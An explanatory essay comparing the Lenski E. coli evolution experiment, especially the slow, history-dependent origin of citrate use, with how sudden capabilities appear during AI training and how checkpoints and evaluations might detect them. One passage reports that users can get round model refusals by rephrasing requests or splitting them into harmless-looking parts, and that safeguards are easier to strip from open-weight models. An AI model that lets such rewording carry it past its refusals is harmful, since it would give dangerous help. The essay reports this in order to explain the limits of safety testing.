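# Sudden, history-dependent capabilities in AI training, and what laboratory evolution teaches about detecting them

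## Evolution in a flask and training on a computer

In experimental evolution, researchers let populations adapt under controlled conditions, sampling and measuring them along the way. Most of the work uses microbes, which breed fast and survive freezing. Occasionally a new trait has appeared suddenly in one population out of many, and biologists have traced it to earlier changes that nobody noticed at the time. A dangerous ability might similarly appear partway through the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, in one training run and not in another, after tests that showed no sign of it. Biologists can restart evolution from bacteria they froze earlier, and developers can restart training from saved copies of a model.

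### Bacteria in a flask

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. They are still evolving, and the laboratory froze samples from generation 82,500 in November 2025, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025).

The routine is deliberately simple, and Lenski describes it in detail in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. Each day someone moves 0.1 mL of the old culture into 9.9 mL of fresh medium, a thin solution in which the sugar glucose is the scarce ingredient. The cells divide until the glucose runs out, then sit idle until the next transfer. Growing back a hundredfold takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, so the cells go through about 6.6 generations a day, and each flask ends the day with some 500 million cells. The experiment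 uses twelve flasks simply because the incubators hold them in multiples of twelve.

Each population grew from a single cell, so nearly all the variation in it had to come from new mutations, which are copying errors in the DNA that a cell passes to its descendants. *Genome dynamics during experimental evolution* (Barrick and Lenski, 2013) gives a rate for single-celled organisms of one single-letter change in every few hundred to several thousand divisions. But cells in a flask divide about half a billion times a day, which produces roughly a hundred thousand new mutations daily, or more. Many of these have almost no effect. Among the rest, harmful mutations greatly outnumber helpful ones.

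Natural selection acts when a mutation changes how many descendants a cell leaves. In these flasks, cells leave more descendants mostly by growing faster, or by starting to grow sooner, after each transfer. Researchers measure the advantage by mixing an evolved strain with its ancestor and counting both before and after a period of competition. If the ratio of evolved to ancestral cells goes from r₀ to r₁ in t generations, the selection coefficient is s = ln(r₁/r₀)/t (McDonald, 2019, *Microbial Experimental Evolution*).

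The same formula, rearranged, gives the speed at which a helpful mutation spreads. Suppose s is 0.1 and the mutant starts as one cell among the five million that go into a fresh flask. Its descendants stay below one percent of the population for roughly 110 generations, and a researcher who examines a hundred cells during that time will probably miss them. Going from one percent to 99 percent takes only another 92 generations, or two weeks. Biologists call this spread a selective sweep, and they say the mutation has reached fixation once every cell carries it.

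Many helpful mutations never get that far. The daily transfer carries over a random one in a hundred cells, so a mutant that exists as a single cell at that moment has a 99 percent chance of being left behind. Random changes of this kind are called genetic drift, and they matter most for rare types and small populations. McDonald writes that, as a rule of thumb, selection has no effect on a mutation when the population size multiplied by s is below one.

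Competition is another obstacle. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so two helpful mutations that arise in different cells cannot end up in the same cell. The two lineages compete and slow each other down, which biologists call clonal interference. Barrick and Lenski think that evolution experiments rarely if ever escape it, which makes the two weeks above a best case. The winning lineage also brings along its other mutations, useful or not, which are known as hitchhikers.

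The laboratory observed a lineage during such a rise in 2024. Six of the twelve populations descend from a variant that forms white colonies on a certain test plate, while the other six form red ones. Alexa Morton, who had just taken over the daily transfers, plated one of the white populations at generation 80,500 and got red and white colonies in about equal numbers. She suspected contamination. She then found a single red colony among a hundred or so white ones on a photograph of the plate from 500 generations earlier. Sequencing ruled out contamination by showing that a mutation had reversed the DNA letter that set the white founder apart from the red one. By generation 80,767, all 54 colonies on her plate were red. The colour change gives no advantage in the flask, so Morton reasoned that it had hitchhiked with some helpful mutation, which she had yet to identify.

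Measurements of visible traits can miss much of this genetic change. Lenski's group inferred about 3.7 sweeps per population from growth measurements over the first 2,000 generations. Genome sequencing, which became affordable many years later, showed about 7.5 accumulated mutations.

Most adaptation in these experiments gradually improves things the cells already do. Barrick and Lenski distinguish this from innovation, the appearance of a new ability, such as growth on a new food. Only one of the twelve populations has so far begun to consume the citrate that had been in the medium all along.

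Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, with glycerol added to protect the cells. The bacteria grow again after thawing, so researchers can compare them with their own descendants in direct competition, restart a population after an accident, or rerun evolution from an earlier point to see whether it turns out the same way. The restart is not quite perfect, because a little glycerol carries over and feeds the cells for a day or two.

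### A model in training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of network that matters most here, takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than guesses.

Training changes the weights in small gradient steps. In each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so the loss is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The program then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction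 that lowers the loss. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small language models for 143,000 steps, with about two million tokens in each batch.

The rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights is the optimizer, and it usually has a memory. AdamW, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With the settings in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that continued the training of an existing model, the averages change at each step like this:

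m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

Ignoring small corrections, the weight then moves by an amount proportional to m/√v. A gradient from ten steps ago still counts about a third as much in m as the newest one. If someone restarts training with the averages m and v erased, the model's next steps will differ from the ones it would have taken.

Chance enters training through the initial weights and the order of the data. A random-number generator determines both, starting from a number called the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues used ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and kept the rest of the recipe constant. Those runs are the closest equivalent to Lenski's twelve flasks, but his populations began almost identical, whereas these models started with different weights.

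A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Each *PolyPythias* run has 154 of them: one from before the first step, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one for every thousand steps after that. The weights alone are enough to test the model as it was at that point. To resume training as if it had never stopped, a developer also needs the optimizer's averages and the position in the data, which a full checkpoint includes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* started from the step 1,907,359 checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers loaded both the weights and the AdamW optimizer's averages, then trained the model on the files for its next stage in the order set by seed 42.

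Large models go through several stages of training, and developers seldom publish all of them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) are an exception. With *Olmo 3*, they released the data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. Their larger model has 32 billion weights. Its pretraining, the long first stage of predicting text, used about 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages of text prediction followed, the first on material rich in mathematics and code and the second on material that included many long documents.

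The team then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. These were first sample answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced its own answers to problems, a scoring procedure rated them, and the updates made highly rated answers more likely. The whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, with 47 of those days spent on pretraining and its two follow-up stages. At two dollars per processor-hour, that would cost about $2.75 million, which makes training twelve copies of such a model much harder than starting twelve flasks of bacteria, as Lenski did.

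The later stages of training are short, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent progress to them and to extra computation while the model is in use. A new ability might therefore appear during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Training resembles evolution only loosely. An ordinary training run has one network rather than a population, so it has no rival lineages or selective sweeps. Gradient descent changes the network in the direction of lower loss, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help.

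### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The loss is an average over many tokens and does not show which tasks a model can do. To find out, developers run evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score is evidence of an ability, but inferring the ability from the score requires an argument. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that anyone who reads a score as a measure of capability has already assumed some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

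A standard theory of this sort comes from the study of human test-takers, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply it to AI. It gives the probability of success on a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time. Nobody observes θ directly; researchers estimate it from many successes and failures.

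A capability is something a model can do when someone prompts it well, gives it tools or lightly trains it for the purpose. A disposition, which many papers call a propensity, is what the model tends to do unprompted. The two can easily differ. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that may know how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so.

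In the formula above, more capability never hurts, but a disposition can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a one percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, and either model can make its mistake even if it can calculate these averages.

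A model can fail a test because it lacks a capability or because it is disposed not to use it. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, however much it knows. That refusal may not hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get round a refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts, and that safeguards are easier to strip from a model whose weights anyone can download. Current tests are not good enough to rule out any given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

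One dangerous capability is giving substantial help with a biological weapon. A model with this capability could take a person with little training through laboratory work that now requires an expert. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which records these releases, adds that it is hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would still hold novices back.

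The same report warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Suppose a developer tests every tenth checkpoint of a model for one such capability and first finds it late in the run. Can such a capability appear without warning partway through training? If so, would the saved checkpoints show when it had become likely?

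## How one bacterial population came to grow on citrate

The most dramatic change so far in Lenski's experiment took place in one of the twelve flasks, where the bacteria began to grow on citrate, a salt of citric acid. The medium in every flask contains 139 micromoles per litre of glucose and 1,700 of citrate, so a cell that could live on citrate would have a large food supply to itself. *E. coli* has the enzymes to break citrate down, but it cannot bring citrate into the cell when oxygen is present. Microbiologists have long treated that inability as a defining trait of the species. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011), a doctoral thesis from Lenski's laboratory, cites only one earlier report, from 1982, of a spontaneous mutant that overcame it.

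The flasks contained citrate by historical accident. In the 1940s the bacteriologist Bernard Davis added it to a growth medium because it helped penicillin kill bacteria, and later laboratories kept using the recipe without lowering the amount.

On 25 January 2003, while doing that day's transfer, Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case of this kind, so the researchers discarded the population and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it turned cloudy again, peaking at about ten times the cloudiness of the other flasks. This time the researchers tested the cells on citrate, and the cells grew. They also carried two mutations that distinguished this population from the other eleven, which ruled out contamination.

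To find out when the ability appeared, Blount tested 1,280 clones from frozen samples, each grown from a single cell. He found no citrate users at generations 30,000, 30,500 or 31,000. They made up about 0.5 percent of the population at generation 31,500, then 15 and 19 percent in the next two samples, but only 1.1 percent at generation 33,000, just before they took over. Blount attributes the dip to clonal interference, since the earliest citrate users barely grew on citrate and a competing lineage probably gained more from a mutation that helped it grow on glucose. The ability had therefore existed for at least 1,500 generations, or more than seven months of daily transfers, before it became visible in the flask. It may be older, since Blount tested fewer than 200 clones per sample on average and could have missed a rarer mutant.

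### Two explanations and three replays

By generation 30,000, each population had gone through billions of mutations. A genome of 4.6 million letters allows only about 14 million different single-letter changes, so any ordinary one-step mutation must have occurred many times in every population. In a 2008 paper that the thesis reprints, Blount, Chris Borland and Lenski considered two explanations for the long delay. The trait might need one extremely rare mutation, such as a particular rearrangement of the chromosome, which could have happened in any population at any time. Or it might be contingent, meaning that it depended on earlier mutations this population happened to have acquired.

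The frozen samples made it possible to test whether the trait depended on earlier mutations. If it did, bacteria thawed from later generations should regain it more often. If it needed only a rare mutation, bacteria from any generation should regain it at the same low rate.

The researchers ran three replay experiments. In one, they copied the conditions of the original flasks, founding 72 populations from clones of twelve different generations and transferring them daily for about 3,700 generations. Four evolved growth on citrate. The other two used plates on which citrate was the only food. In the smaller, five of 340 plates, each with about 390 million cells, produced citrate users within 59 days. In the larger, the researchers grew 2,800 cultures of 10 to 20 billion cells each and spread each culture on its own plate. Eight produced citrate users within 45 days.

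| Generation of the starting clones | Flask replay | Smaller plate replay | Larger plate replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 29,000 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 120 | 4 of 1,000 |
| 30,000 to 32,500 | 4 of 36 | 5 of 180 | 4 of 1,000 |
| All | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

All 17 recurrences came from clones of generation 20,000 or later. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers reassigned the successes at random a million times and counted how often the average generation of the successful clones was at least as late as the real one. The probability was 0.0085 for the flask replay, 0.0007 for the smaller plate replay, and 0.08 for the larger one, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The combined probability for all three was below 0.0001.

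The larger plate replay gave the weakest result mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 evolved the trait twice. The replay also leaves the timing of any change uncertain. If all 2,800 cultures had been equally likely to succeed, all eight successes would still have come from generation 20,000 or later about 7 percent of the time. The evidence that later clones are more likely to evolve the trait is much stronger than the evidence for a change specifically at generation 20,000.

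Blount also estimated how often cells mutate to use citrate. If a fraction P₀ of cultures, each with N cells, produces no mutant, the mutation rate per cell per generation is

μ = −ln P₀ / N

Blount grew 280 new cultures from seven clones that had regained the trait in the replays. Two of the cultures produced citrate users, a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³. The ancestor produced none among 8.4 trillion cells, so its rate is probably below 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. That implies at least a twofold increase, and Blount thinks the true figure is much higher, but two successes leave a wide margin of error. Blount also measured the rate of an unrelated mutation, and the ancestor and the later clones matched to within one percent, so the later clones were not mutating faster in general.

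### An old gene under a new switch

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 clones from different points in the population's history. They divide the origin of growth on citrate into potentiation, which made the trait possible; actualization, which first produced it; and refinement, which made it effective.

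Actualization was a copying error. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. The gene is normally off when oxygen is present, because its promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches it on, is inactive then. The error duplicated a segment of 2,933 DNA letters, which put a second copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. That promoter is active when oxygen is present, so the cell began to make the protein.

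Several tests support this account. All 33 citrate-using clones screened had the duplication, and none of 27 non-users from the same period did. Thirteen descendants of a citrate user lost the ability, and all of them had also lost the duplication. When the researchers inserted the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a clone that could not use citrate, the clone became a very weak citrate user. After the glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, far longer than the day between transfers. Even so, it had an advantage of about one percent over its parent in the ordinary medium.

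At first, this ability was too weak to be of much use. Blount and colleagues found that later citrate users had more copies of the new arrangement, up to nine in one clone. When they put the arrangement on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a cell carries in many copies, and gave it to a clone from generation 32,000, the clone grew strongly on citrate. They concluded that extra copies could explain the population boom. They also found a mutation near another gene, *dctA*, in one of two clones from generation 33,000, but doubted that it mattered much because the clone without it grew better.

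Later work attributed the larger role to *dctA*. Quandt, Deatherage and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive genomewide recombination and sequencing reveals a key refinement step*, repeatedly crossed a citrate user from generation 33,000 with the ancestor, kept the offspring that grew on citrate, and sequenced them to see which mutations they had retained. The CitT transporter brings in citrate by exporting smaller molecules such as succinate, so with each such exchange the cell gains six carbon atoms and loses four. The *dctA* mutation switches on a second transporter that brings the succinate back, and the cell can use it or exchange it for more citrate.

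An ancestral cell given only the *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation grows well on citrate, so the earlier mutations were not essential to this ability. Quandt and colleagues suggested that the earlier mutations helped cells with the *citT* duplication survive among their competitors until the *dctA* mutation arose.

### What the earlier mutations did

By generation 20,000 the population had split into three lineages that coexisted in the flask. Blount and colleagues assigned most of the replayed clones to a lineage. In the lineage that later produced the citrate users, 8 of 37 clones had re-evolved the trait, compared with 2 of 97 and 2 of 55 in the others. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0003). Because all three lineages could produce the trait but one did so far more often, the researchers inferred at least two potentiating mutations, one before the lineages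 split and another in the successful lineage.

In each of 19 citrate users that evolved again in the replays, the researchers found changes to *citT*, but the kind of change varied. Some had duplications with different boundaries, some had a mobile piece of DNA inserted nearby, and one had a large stretch of chromosome reversed. This variety suggests that no earlier mutation had made the duplication easier, for example by rearranging the DNA around *citT*, because the replays should then have produced much the same duplication each time.

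Alternatively, the earlier mutations might have changed what the cell could do with citrate once it got in. Geneticists use the term epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on others. Blount and colleagues put the plasmid into the ancestor and into one clone from each lineage. The clone from the successful lineage grew quickly and consistently on citrate, while the ancestor and the other clones grew slowly and erratically. The researchers took this as clear evidence of epistasis, though they could not rule out that the earlier mutations had also made the rearrangement easier.

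*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) traced part of the effect to a mutation in *gltA*, the gene for citrate synthase. This enzyme acts at the start of the cycle in which cells burn fuel for energy, and a product of that cycle normally slows it down. It took about 18 times as much of the product to slow the mutant enzyme by the same amount, so the enzyme kept running.

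To test whether the *gltA* mutation mattered, the researchers restored the original *gltA* gene in the earliest known citrate user, from generation 31,500, and in a descendant that had lost the *citT* duplication. The duplication had little effect on how well cells competed when they carried the mutated *gltA*, but it was severely harmful with the original gene because cells paused much longer before starting to grow. A cell that acquired the duplication without the *gltA* mutation would almost certainly have left no surviving descendants.

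The *gltA* mutation had spread because it helped cells use acetate, not because of any effect on citrate use. *E. coli* excretes acetate while it grows on glucose and consumes it afterwards. In ordinary medium, the mutation gave one of two tested clones an advantage of about 3.5 percent and the other no measurable benefit. With extra acetate in the medium, both benefited. But in the ancestor, the mutation made growth on acetate worse, so its benefit depended on earlier changes.

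Quandt and colleagues first detected the *gltA* mutation at generation 25,000. At generation 30,000 it was too rare for them to detect, but by 33,500 nearly every cell carried it, because the successful citrate users had inherited it. Once cells could use citrate fully, the mutation became harmful. Further *gltA* mutations that reduced the enzyme's activity then spread, and by generation 38,000 one of them had taken over.

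### A trait that was useful too early

These results suggested that the *citT* duplication would have been useless or harmful without the right earlier mutations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested this directly and found a less orderly history. They inserted one active copy of *citT* into the chromosomes of the ancestor and 24 clones from the population, then competed each modified strain against a matching strain without it. Using a single copy was important because a plasmid supplies many, which exaggerates how well the first citrate users could grow on citrate.

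They grouped clones near the main line of descent that responded in similar ways:

| Clones tested | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

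Activating *citT*, the first step towards growth on citrate, was probably slightly useful at the start of the experiment. It became harmful as the bacteria adapted to glucose, then neutral, then useful again. In five clones, active *citT* reduced fitness by more than 20 percent, although the four worst cases seem to have arisen on side branches. Leon and colleagues call such clones anti-potentiated.

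Leon and colleagues think competition kept the ancestor's descendants from switching on *citT* while it was still useful. Early in the experiment, many other mutations occurred more often and improved growth on glucose more. A lineage with a one or two percent advantage would soon lose to a lineage with one of these mutations. As the populations adapted, the remaining improvements grew smaller, and by generation 29,000 switching on *citT* gave a larger advantage than a typical successful mutation. A weak citrate user could now survive long enough to acquire the *dctA* mutation.

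The evidence is strongest for the harmful period. The benefit in the ancestor, measured on its own, was only one percent, close to the smallest difference the method can detect. The argument about competition relies on comparing measured benefits with two models of how fast the population was adapting. Nobody has yet rerun the early experiment with less competition to see whether citrate users survive.

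The researchers also looked for mutations that coincided with the changes. One in *nadR*, a gene that affects how cells handle energy, appeared on the branch where *citT* became harmful. The *gltA* mutation and another that makes cells burn more acetate appeared on the branch where the harm disappeared. Quandt and colleagues tested the *gltA* mutation, but the other two are only possible causes, because further mutations occurred on the same branches.

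Leon and colleagues found no sign that the other bacteria in the flask had helped. When they mixed the two competing strains into a sample of the population from generation 31,000, the advantage of active *citT* was 0.9 percent, if anything smaller than when the two strains competed alone.

### The dispute over fast-evolving citrate users

In 2016 Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde of the University of Idaho, with their colleague van Hofwegen, challenged the idea that the trait depended on history, after producing bacteria that could grow on citrate in weeks. Minnich and Hovde (2025) restate the argument in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

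Another team grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food and obtained many independent citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. Sequencing showed the same kind of change as in Lenski's population: extra copies of *citT*, one of which had come under a promoter that works in oxygen. The team also repeated Lenski's procedure but transferred the cultures weekly instead of daily, and citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. Finally, they moved the mutation into a strain that had never evolved on citrate, and that strain could then grow on citrate too.

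Minnich and Hovde attribute the long delay in Lenski's experiment to the daily transfer schedule. Extra copies of *citT* arise and disappear easily. They help a cell when it has plenty of citrate but no glucose, but selection can act against them during the rest of the day. With a week between transfers, cells with extra copies have time to multiply, which raises the chance that one of them will acquire a working promoter.

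Minnich and Hovde argue that the choice of strain also matters. They used K-12, a common laboratory strain, whereas Lenski's bacteria belong to a strain called B. In K-12, succinate outside the cell automatically switches on *dctA*. Strain B has a five-letter deletion in the gene for the sensor that detects succinate, so it needs an additional mutation to switch *dctA* on. They think that all twelve populations would probably have evolved growth on citrate quickly if Lenski had started with K-12.

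Leon and colleagues had replied in 2018 that when citrate is the only food, a cell that can use even a little of it beats cells that cannot grow at all. It does not matter that the mutation slows growth on glucose, and no rival can win by using glucose better. In Lenski's flasks, by contrast, fresh glucose arrives every day and the cells spend only about 16 to 18 hours without it. Minnich and Hovde answer that strong and weak selection led to the same genetic result, which they consider the most important finding.

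The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Quandt and colleagues had also found that the *citT* and *dctA* changes were enough to make the ancestor grow on citrate. The Idaho experiments show convincingly that *E. coli* can acquire the trait quickly when conditions favour it, but they do not explain why later clones of strain B regained it more often than earlier ones in Blount's replays.

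Minnich and Hovde put the chance of activating *citT* at about 10⁻⁵ and of the *dctA* mutation at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁴ for both. They compare this with the 10¹⁴ cells they say it took to reach generation 33,000, but at some 500 million new cells a day, one flask would have produced only about 2.5 × 10¹² by then. Multiplying the two chances also assumes that a single cell must acquire both mutations at once, whereas the weak citrate users in Lenski's flask survived for many generations before they improved. A rate of 10⁻¹⁴ would fit Blount's failure to find a mutant among the ancestral cells, but this is the rare-mutation explanation, in which the rate stays constant, and the replays are evidence against it.

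The replays are also hard for the other side to explain. If starvation on citrate hides the influence of earlier mutations, as Leon and colleagues expect, it should have done so in Blount's two plate experiments, where citrate was also the only food. Yet no clone from before generation 20,000 succeeded there. The plasmid tests suggest one reason, because later bacteria of the successful lineage made better use of citrate once they could take it in. The earlier mutations may therefore have helped in two ways, by improving growth on citrate and by removing the penalty for switching on *citT* in glucose medium.

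### The population since then

Some bacteria that could not grow on citrate (non-users) survived alongside the citrate users. When Blount mixed users and non-users from generation 33,000 in different proportions, the non-users settled at about one percent whatever their starting share, because they grew faster on glucose. A lineage of non-users also survived the takeover in the main experiment, according to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*. The citrate users later acquired a defect in DNA repair that made them accumulate mutations much faster. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) examines how citrate users evolve when citrate is their only food.

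Minnich and Hovde confirm that no other population in Lenski's experiment had begun to grow on citrate by 2025. All twelve populations acquired mutations in *nadR*, so Leon and colleagues suspect that some of the others are also in a state where the first step towards using citrate is harmful. The others may still evolve the ability, however, because none of the populations had lost either *citT* or *dctA* through generation 50,000.

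## What counts as a sudden appearance

Bacteria that could use citrate took over a flask in Lenski's experiment within weeks, but Blount found their forerunners in samples frozen about 1,500 generations earlier. Whether the trait appeared suddenly depends on whether one measures only the takeover or the whole period since the forerunners arose.

A change is abrupt if it takes a short time compared with the time before it. Suppose a measure stays flat until time t₁ and finishes rising at t₂. Its relative width is

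w = (t₂ − t₁) / t₁

and a smaller w means a more abrupt change. No particular value separates abrupt from gradual, so anyone who claims that something appeared suddenly has to specify the measure, the time axis and the moment at which the clock starts. A helpful mutation with a ten percent advantage, for example, takes about 110 generations to reach one percent of the population and another 92 to reach 99 percent. If the clock starts when the mutation arises, w is 0.84, which is hardly abrupt. If the mutation arises at generation 30,000 and the clock starts with the experiment, w is 0.003.

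### Small models and large ones

AI researchers often call sudden abilities emergent, but the best-known use of the word compares models of different sizes rather than one model over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and gives dozens of examples. Among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, only those with at least 13 billion weights scored much above zero on sums with two- and three-digit numbers. Among Google's LaMDA models, the threshold was 68 billion.

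Such jumps were hard to foresee. On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the design of the network or its training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the changes they had in mind to either one.

Each point on these graphs is a separate model, so a jump between two points does not mean that any model gained an ability suddenly during its own training. Some jumps that appear as models get larger could not happen during training. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. Adding the missing layer makes the task possible, whatever the scoring method, but the number of layers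 does not change during an ordinary training run.

Luck can also make performance seem to jump as models get larger. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which models of the same size did well or badly depending on the random seed. The share that did well rose gradually with size. Suppose that share is 20 percent for small models, 50 percent for medium ones and 80 percent for large ones. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has about a one in three chance of seeing the small and medium models fail and the large one succeed. It might conclude that the ability appears at a certain size, even though the chance of success rises gradually.

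### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score had produced many of the reported jumps. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance of an exact match, with every token right, is then

p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

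| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises, but the exact-match rate barely moves at first. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 brings the rate to only about 3 percent, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 25 percentage points.

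A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The test would need about 3,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the same answers improved steadily with model size. When they added many more questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact matches. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. Over 92 percent of those abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

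Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved with scale even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model does not have to write a long answer. To address this for multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score. For a two-way choice, this is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option. The jumps disappeared under this score.

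Their argument explains how steady progress can look sudden, but it does not explain why p improves on a particular task or predict when it will. The formula is also approximate, since errors in one answer are seldom independent. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility that some emergent abilities are real.

The jump in exact matches still matters even if p rises smoothly. If a laboratory procedure has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right half the time is almost useless as a guide, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will usually succeed. A developer can anticipate this improvement by scoring the steps separately.

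Some jumps remain even with continuous scores, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during pretraining. Accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. But these scores are plotted against loss, which may take many thousands of steps to fall slightly late in training, so a change that looks sudden on the plot could be quite gradual in time.

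### Skills that appear during a training run

The clearest evidence of jumps during training comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Pythia, a family of open language models, using the same five sizes and ten seeds per size as *PolyPythias*, with most checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

In one of their tasks, copying, the researchers gave the model a sequence of tokens, then the same sequence without its last token, and checked whether the model predicted the missing one. They counted the skill as acquired once the correct token became the model's most likely prediction. To find that point, they tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of the half that contained the change, and so on. This search works only if a model keeps a skill after acquiring it, and they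 confirmed that it does.

All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some of the smaller models never did. Among those that learned, larger models learned sooner on average, though when they learned varied widely from seed to seed. There was similar variation on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

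In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low until one checkpoint and was much higher at the next. The answer is a single token, so the exact-match arithmetic cannot account for this. Probability is not a perfectly neutral measure either, because a language model uses an exponential function to convert each token's raw score into a probability. A steady rise in the correct token's raw score would produce an S-shaped curve in its probability. The researchers therefore needed to look inside the network to see whether something there had also changed abruptly.

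Pythia models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which calculates how much every token should draw on each earlier token. Those amounts form the head's attention pattern. Between the last checkpoint without the copying skill and the first one with it, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing it, one on the previous token and the other on the token that the model needed to copy.

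To test whether the new patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text but replaced only one head's attention pattern with its pattern from the later checkpoint. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the swap raised the probability of the correct token. No single head was enough to recover most of the improvement, but swapping the patterns of the top heads together, up to 16 of them, did.

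The earlier checkpoint must therefore have contained most of the other components needed for the task. This is good evidence that the model lacked the attention patterns, but copying is a favourable case because a pattern that points to the token to be copied already supplies much of the answer. The researchers also chose the heads for their effect on the same example they used to measure the recovery.

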